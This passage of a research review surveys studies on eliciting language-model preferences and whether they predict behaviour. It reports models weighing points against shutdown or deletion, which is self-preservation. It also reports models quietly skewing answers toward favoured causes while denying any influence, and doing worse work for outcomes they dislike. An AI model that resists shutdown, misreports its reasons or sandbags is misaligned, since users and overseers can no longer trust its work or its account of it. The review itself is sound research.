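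More basically, the formats can also disagree because each outcome on the ramps has its own scale. Strength 5 can mean a 50% chance of deletion for one outcome and a moderately long period of human oversight for another. Someone who would much rather face oversight than deletion might still give up the points at a lower strength for oversight than for deletion. Their rankings would then differ between the ramp and the forced choice without being inconsistent, because the two formats measure different things. But both produce a ranking of the outcomes, and a paper could present either one as "the model's preferences".

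### Choices that never change

Hung took the numbered ramp from Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), who used it in *Beyond Mimicry* to test eight models. In their game, a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, and the prompt tells it to maximise its points. In five scenarios, picking 3 also has a consequence, such as shutdown, deletion or reduced computing power, whose strength ranges from 0 to 10. Strength 0 has no effect and serves as a control. A sixth scenario instead offers free time for picking 2. The researchers collected 50 answers at each strength.

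A model's preferences counted as coherent in a scenario if its choices changed substantially as the strength rose, either gradually or in one jump. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario (10.4%) qualified. Another 17 showed a weak trade-off, and 26 (54.2%) showed none.

This can be consistent with the low cycle rates in Utility Engineering, because a cycle rate measures whether choices fit a ranking, while a ramp tests whether the model will trade one thing for another. In 14 of the 26 combinations without a trade-off, the model gave the same answer at every strength. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in all six scenarios. A model that always takes the three points would produce no cycles, because its choices fit a ranking in which more points are better and consequences don't matter. It is also following the prompt's instructions, so its answers don't show whether it cares about shutdown.

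The definition of coherence also allows for little noise. Suppose a model takes the points 100% of the time at strength 0, 90% at strength 1, and so on down to 0% at strength 10. With 50 answers at each strength, the observed share would rise by chance at some step more than half the time, and the rule would then rate the model as weak at best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always taking the points to never taking them as restrictions on its capabilities grew, but it still counted as weak because the change wasn't steady enough. Mikaelson and colleagues describe their thresholds as somewhat arbitrary, and 10.4% probably understates how often models made sensible trade-offs.

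The controls provide stronger evidence against some of the models. In the shutdown scenario, the fitted curve implies that GPT-4o took the three points only about 10% of the time at strength 0, when no shutdown would follow. It seems to have reacted more to the mention of shutdown than to the threat of it. Adding to the prompt that this was the final round lowered GPT-4o's switching point for human oversight from 7.3 to 3.8 but barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers.

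### Stated interests, rooms and questionnaires

Hung had planned a format in which the model acts in a small environment, but the sprint ended before it was ready. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, had already compared what models say they like with what they do. They asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about, then let each model explore four virtual rooms of letters. One room held letters on the model's stated interests. The others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

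In some sessions, the researchers charged the model 20 coins to enter its favourite room and 2 to enter the room with criticism. In others, they paid it 2 coins to enter its favourite room and 20 to enter the room with criticism. The table shows the share of letters that each model read in its favourite room, where 25% would be an even split.

| Model | Free to enter | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
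|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | about 20% |

Opus 4's choices matched its stated interests in all three conditions, so some preferences hold in what a model does as well as in what it says. Sonnet 4 clearly favoured the matching room when entry was free and still read slightly more letters there than in any other room when entering it cost the most, but it switched to reading criticism when that paid best. Sonnet 3.7's choices hardly matched its stated interests. Even the matches may reflect a general taste for open-ended discussion, because none of the other rooms held ordinary conversation on topics the model hadn't chosen.

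The coins are difficult to interpret. They bought nothing, and the models received them for entering a room, whether or not they read a letter there. Some models went in and out of the room that gave the most coins just to collect them.

Tagliabue and Dung also gave the Claude models and Hermes 3.1 a 42-item questionnaire on psychological wellbeing, asking each item in a new conversation. Total scores can range from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178 in the plain version and 204 when the prompt asked it to answer in a code block. Sonnet 3.7 went from 210 to 253 when it first had to judge an unrelated dialogue between two friends. Repeated runs of the same version usually differed by only a few points, far less than these shifts. Tagliabue and Dung compare the effect to nudging a radio dial and landing on a different, equally clear station.

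Answers within each version were nearly always consistent by the researchers' test, which checks that a model's answers to related items don't vary too much. But a model that answered "neither agree nor disagree" to every item would also pass, with a total of 168. Three of the four models averaged within 10 points of that total on the plain version, so a habit of neutral answers could explain part of the consistency.

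### Choosing while writing something else

Chatbots usually compare states of the world while doing something else, such as writing an article or essay. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the writing task affects which outcomes models prefer. Five models compared all 1,225 pairs of 50 outcomes, mostly adapted from Utility Engineering, while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In a fifth, neutral format, they only answered the question. The models could reason briefly before choosing, and the researchers showed every pair in both orders, ten times each.

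The overall ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of outcomes moved by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts. As in Utility Engineering, extreme outcomes such as nuclear war keep the correlation high while the order of those in between changes. For Qwen3 30B, the ranking of outcomes about human lives correlated at only 0.42 between the two contexts that differed most. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from copying and modifying itself above averting one death in six of seven world regions. In the news article, the Reddit post and the neutral version, it did not rank it above averting a death in any region.

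Exchange rates varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five rates was 2.47 times the smallest, though noise alone would make this ratio greater than 1. The typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. Trhlik and colleagues also define an exchange rate as the ratio of two utilities, with "no change" set to zero, so their figure isn't directly comparable with the number of lives per life in Utility Engineering. When Qwen3 30B answered without reasoning first, as models did in Utility Engineering, the median factor fell from 2.33 to 1.36. Reasoning therefore gave the context more influence, even though Mazeika had said that reasoning brought exchange rates between lives closer to 1.

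In a related experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 tests. Rewording the prompt did so in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150. So the usual robustness checks, which vary the wording, miss most of the variation caused by context. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether this variation comes from a real change in the model's preferences or from the model predicting what a Reddit reader would like to hear.

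The format in which a model has to answer can also affect its measured preferences. In a small experiment from 2026, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs of twelve tasks, ranging from designing a sea creature to making a deadly virus. They answered in ordinary prose in one version and filled in a fixed data format in the other. The format didn't change which tasks the models preferred to doing nothing, but it changed the strength of some preferences by more than the margin of error. The models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks when answering in prose, while the fixed format forced them to pick one.

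*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) appears to show the opposite. It had four models choose which of two qualities a future update should improve, in eight versions of the question. The versions varied who received the update, who chose, and whether improving one quality reduced the other. Only 26 of 384 comparisons with the basic version showed a significant shift, and 16 of those came from replacing "you" with another AI assistant. But all eight versions were forced choices with almost the same text, so this was a milder test than Hung's. Swapping the order of the two qualities also changed the winner in 46% of pairs for Claude Sonnet 5 and 44% for Qwen3.8-27B. The study scored these pairs as ties, which artificially steadies the ranking and makes real shifts harder to see.

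### When a ranking belongs to the model

A measured ranking means little without the format, the context and the role that the prompt assigns, just as a boiling point means little without the air pressure. No one can yet predict how a ranking will change with the format, but some regularities have begun to appear. All five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested rated poorer countries relatively higher when writing a video script and richer ones relatively higher when answering the bare question.

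Something inside a model may also stay constant when its rankings change. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports a direction in the internal activations of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B that tracks the models' task preferences as they shift between prompts and situations. If that holds more widely, a model has a general way of representing what it currently favours, while its rankings depend on the role it is playing.

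How much the question format matters depends on the claim. It is safe to say that models rank nuclear war below receiving a dollar, since the broad order held in every context that Trhlik and colleagues tried. A claim that one model is more averse to deletion than another needs support from formats as different as a forced choice and a ramp, and even then it may not predict effort or later action. Claims about exchange rates between lives are the least secure, because those rates also changed when the prompt specified who would die.

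Developers already act on such measurements. Anthropic, for example, has committed to interviewing its models before it retires them and publishing their answers. Deletion of weights and memory across conversations are two of the most relevant subjects for those interviews, and both are among the four on which Hung could not distinguish the models using these formats. Asking a retiring model the same questions in several very different formats would take little effort and would show which of its answers depend on how the question is asked.

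## Do measured preferences predict what a model does?

All five of Hung's formats, like nearly every test before them, record a model's answers to questions about outcomes. They don't measure whether the model acts accordingly, and neither do the cycle rate, Kendall's coefficient or the accuracy of a fitted utility model. The alphabetical program's ranking, for example, predicts only the program's answers to more questions of the same kind.

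A model's consistent ranking of outcomes could have one of three explanations. It could reflect only a disposition to answer a certain kind of question, in which case it should predict answers to similar questions and little else. It could reflect the opinions of a persona, the character a model plays, which by default is a helpful assistant. The ranking should then also predict the advice that character gives and what it refuses to do, and it should change when the model plays a different character. Or the ranking could reflect goals that guide the model's actions, in which case it should predict how hard the model works for an outcome, even when nobody asks for its opinion.

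### Advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models, labeled A to E. They asked each model which of two entities has the more positive impact on the world, covering all 2,556 pairs of 72 entities five times each and alternating the order. The models also ranked 36 of the entities directly, and the two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 for every model. As a check, the models sorted the entities alphabetically, which they did almost perfectly. The alphabetical order barely correlated with their rankings by impact (0.06 to 0.09), so the models were not simply ranking entities alphabetically when asked about impact.

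In separate conversations, a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities to give it to. The models' recommendations correlated with their earlier rankings at 0.94 to 0.98. That is at least as close as the agreement between the two ways of measuring the preferences, which suggests that the donation question is nearly the same as the preference question. Someone who asks where to donate is mostly asking where the money will do the most good. Even a mere disposition to answer such questions would predict this result.

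The refusals are more informative. When a model declined to advise, the researchers resent the request up to 100 times and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when the entities ranked lower (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). A user would see the refusals but no sign that the model's opinion of the entity was involved. But a third factor could explain both results. If training makes a model wary of divisive organisations, it may rank them lower and also avoid recommending them. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish a cause.

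A model's goals should also affect how well it performs. In one test, a user asked for help with a yes-or-no question about a passage and promised to donate the prize for a correct answer to a named entity. Models B and C were more accurate when they ranked the entity higher, Model D tended to be less accurate, and Models A and E showed no clear pattern. Even Model C's accuracy rose only from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

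On longer tasks that required web searches or solving hacking puzzles, preferences made no significant difference for any model, but these tests could not have detected an effect as small as Model C's. The researchers compared only the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked entities, with 1,325 runs for each group on the search tasks. If a model solved 70% of those tasks, the sampling error would be about 3.5 percentage points either way.

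Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects. Training to be helpful may override the preferences, which could then reappear in situations where that training has less influence. Or the preferences may be shallow associations that produce a consistent ranking but don't drive behaviour. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it shows little about deliberate action because the models' reasoning was kept to a minimum.

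### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used preferred outcomes as rewards in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the method of Utility Engineering with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Each outcome was a political policy, a number of animals saved, or a number of people of a particular religion or country saved. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, so by the usual standard these models have coherent preferences.

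The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's text won. The two prompts in a pair differed only in this outcome, with one outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other models compared the two texts in both orders without seeing the promised outcomes.

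| Difference between the two prompts | Share won by the first text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

These shares exclude ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons in the first row. The plea for effort had an effect of about 208 Elo points, compared with at most about 25 for the preferred outcome, based on the upper end of its interval.

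The plea is the main control. The judges rated the writing better with the plea in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the first row doesn't mean that the models already write as well as they can, or that the judges can't recognise better work. The harmful outcomes, such as funding for weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, serve as a second control. They made the writing worse, so the models were not simply ignoring what the sponsor would fund.

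Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the preferred outcomes were too weak to matter. The win rate didn't rise steadily with the gap in utility, but it reached 57.3% in the 10% of pairs with the widest gaps. In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, Ackerman attributes this figure to the political policies. The models seem to have written worse for policies they disliked rather than better for those they liked. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

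### What the null result leaves open

One commenter on the post suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes did change the models' writing when presented in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning expressed belief that the competition was real much more often than suspicion. This is a good answer to the claim that the models ignored the stakes altogether.

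The objection that the low-ranked outcomes were mostly good ones is harder to answer. In three of the four groups, every outcome involved saving lives, and one model's lowest-ranked outcomes included saving one person from Norway. A writer who cares about saving lives has a reason to try hard for one person as well as for sixty. The test would then miss a real preference, because effort need not grow in proportion to what is at stake.

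The prompt also told the models to focus solely on the topic of the text, so a model that follows instructions would ignore the prize, whatever it preferred. The plea for effort is itself an instruction. It shows that models can write better when told to, but not that a desire could have the same effect. Another commenter asked how people behave in the same situation. Nobody has tested this, and it's not obvious that a person would write a better 300-word essay on bike lanes if the prize were for pandas rather than cockroaches.

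The results for harmful outcomes may even be evidence for preferences, since the models did worse work for outcomes they would presumably rank last. Zhou and Ackerman treat this as a response instilled by training, and they chose these outcomes without consulting the models' rankings. But a trained aversion is still an aversion, and it affects behaviour if it lowers the quality of a model's work. Together with the results for disliked policies, this suggests that models may hold back for outcomes they reject, even though they don't try harder for outcomes they favour.

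The study gives good evidence that a high place in the ranking doesn't motivate these models to write better. It doesn't support the broader claim that the models have no preferences that guide their actions. It also left out the most capable models because of their cost.

### What medical decisions imply

Another way to test a stated preference is to work backwards from decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models patient records and had them diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, each model estimated the probability that the patient was ill. The researchers then estimated how bad each kind of error would have to be for the decisions to make sense.

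For example, suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral. If the probability of illness is p, the expected penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing the illness and 5p for ruling it out. To minimize the expected penalty, a model should rule the illness out when p is below 10%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between. A model that switches at those two points acts as if it had these penalties, even if its answers to direct questions imply different ones.

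Yamin and colleagues also asked the models to state their costs. The table shows how often each set of costs led to the decision that the model actually made.

| Model | Stated costs | Costs inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The models generally rated a missed illness as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. Asking them to compare the two errors for a specific patient didn't reliably reduce this mismatch.

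The inferred costs have an advantage in this comparison because they come from the same decisions they are tested on. The scores in the last column also don't prove much by themselves. A model that always defers is like the program that always picks the first option, and it would match a deferral cost of zero every time. Some models did defer almost every time on some of the medical data.

A stricter test is whether the inferred costs predict decisions under a new prompt. Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, then compared the actual improvement with the improvement predicted from the inferred costs. The two correlated at 0.56, so the inferred costs had some predictive value beyond the original decisions. But when they instead gave the models the true probability of illness, the correlation was −0.26. The models had become more reluctant to defer, as if the probability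 had changed their preferences as well as their beliefs.

A similar gap appears in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences from standard questionnaire-like tasks with those inferred from strategic play. The models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment in the standard tasks than in the games. Both results are evidence against treating a stated ranking as a description of a model's goals. They are consistent with an assistant that readily expresses concern for patients, partners and the environment but makes its decisions on some other basis.

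### Preferences that affect other answers

The best evidence that measured preferences predict behavior comes from tasks in which the model should keep its preferences out of the answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In new conversations, a group of friends asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random. For GPT-5.5, an activity's rating correlated at 0.82 with how often the model picked it.

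Giving GPT-5.5 a clock reduced the correlation only to 0.53. The model could have used the clock as a source of random numbers, but it often read the time before deciding which activity an even or odd number stood for. With a coin-flip tool, which leaves less room for interpretation, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at the maximum reasoning setting.

The ratings might reflect what a model thinks is good for the friends rather than what it likes. Betley and colleagues found that the model's own ratings usually explained the choices better, but the two sets of scores were too similar to settle the question. An assistant that quietly steers people away from a risky outing may be acting on an opinion about their welfare, which fits both the persona and goal readings.

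In another test, models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's own median estimate, so an unbiased model would give an answer on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. The Claude models often denied in their reasoning that the bet influenced them.

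These models acted to bring about an outcome, but Zhou and Ackerman's models didn't. One difference is that a model can get the result it favours on the giraffe question by choosing among many defensible estimates, while winning an essay competition requires better writing. A preference may be strong enough to influence a choice between acceptable answers but too weak to improve the work.

An exploratory experiment in the same study did measure effort. The researchers asked models to send bitcoin to a recipient using a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. The number of attempts correlated with how much the model said it would like a donation to that recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is the most direct evidence that stated preferences predict effort, but it is weak because, with only about 15 recipients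 per model, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate how motivated they were to do various tasks, and had other models grade their work. The ratings correlated with overall performance at 0.33 to 0.41. When the models had to choose between two tasks and carry one out, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, they tended to choose the one they had rated higher.

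Ackerman points out that a model's rating of a task may reflect how well it expects to do. A model that gives a low rating to counting to a billion may just expect to fail. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome. Nahum and colleagues found the same asymmetry as Zhou and Ackerman. Telling a model that a task was pointless reliably made its work worse, but promising it $1,000 made it more likely to choose a task without consistently improving its work.

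### A character's opinions can still matter

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* gives evidence that rankings belong to a persona. When Gemma-3-27B played an evil character, its preferences among tasks correlated at −0.15 with those of the default assistant. Yet the internal direction that tracks the assistant's preferences still predicted some of the evil character's (correlation 0.24). As the model chose between two tasks, the researchers also added this direction to its processing of one and subtracted it from its processing of the other. The chance of the model choosing a given task moved from about 1% to 99% depending on which task they boosted, and the same intervention worked on the other characters they tried.

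The experiment shows that an internal representation influences which task the model chooses and then carries out. A mere habit of answering questions would hardly need such a representation. But what the model represents as good depends on the character it is playing, which supports the persona reading. The experiment doesn't show that the model works harder for outcomes it prefers, a link that Zhou and Ackerman failed to find.

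The case against relying on stated rankings is strongest for predicting effort, hidden sabotage or decisions under uncertainty. For example, a model that ranks one country's citizens below another's may do equally good work for both. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* similarly found that rankings drawn from chat answers sometimes predicted behaviour on new questions but were "not super consistent".

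There is reason to take the rankings seriously even if models don't pursue them as goals. Chatbots give a lot of advice, and in Slama and colleagues' study that advice followed the rankings almost exactly. Users who ask where to donate get the model's opinions whether or not it would act to support those causes itself. Utility Engineering also found that larger models more often named their highest-utility outcome when they could answer in their own words. We would also worry about a person who openly valued some nationalities less than others, even without proof that he treated them worse.

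More capable models may also be more coherent across different kinds of question. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for the most capable models tested, a single underlying state was enough to reconstruct their behaviour across 16 prompts that asked for different kinds of answers and decisions. That study concerns beliefs, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, but Yamin and colleagues' results suggest that preferences are less stable. If preferences also become more coherent as models become more capable, the gap between what models say they prefer and what they do should narrow. Researchers could check this by repeating the essay competition with each new generation of models, using outcomes the models dislike as well as ones they like.
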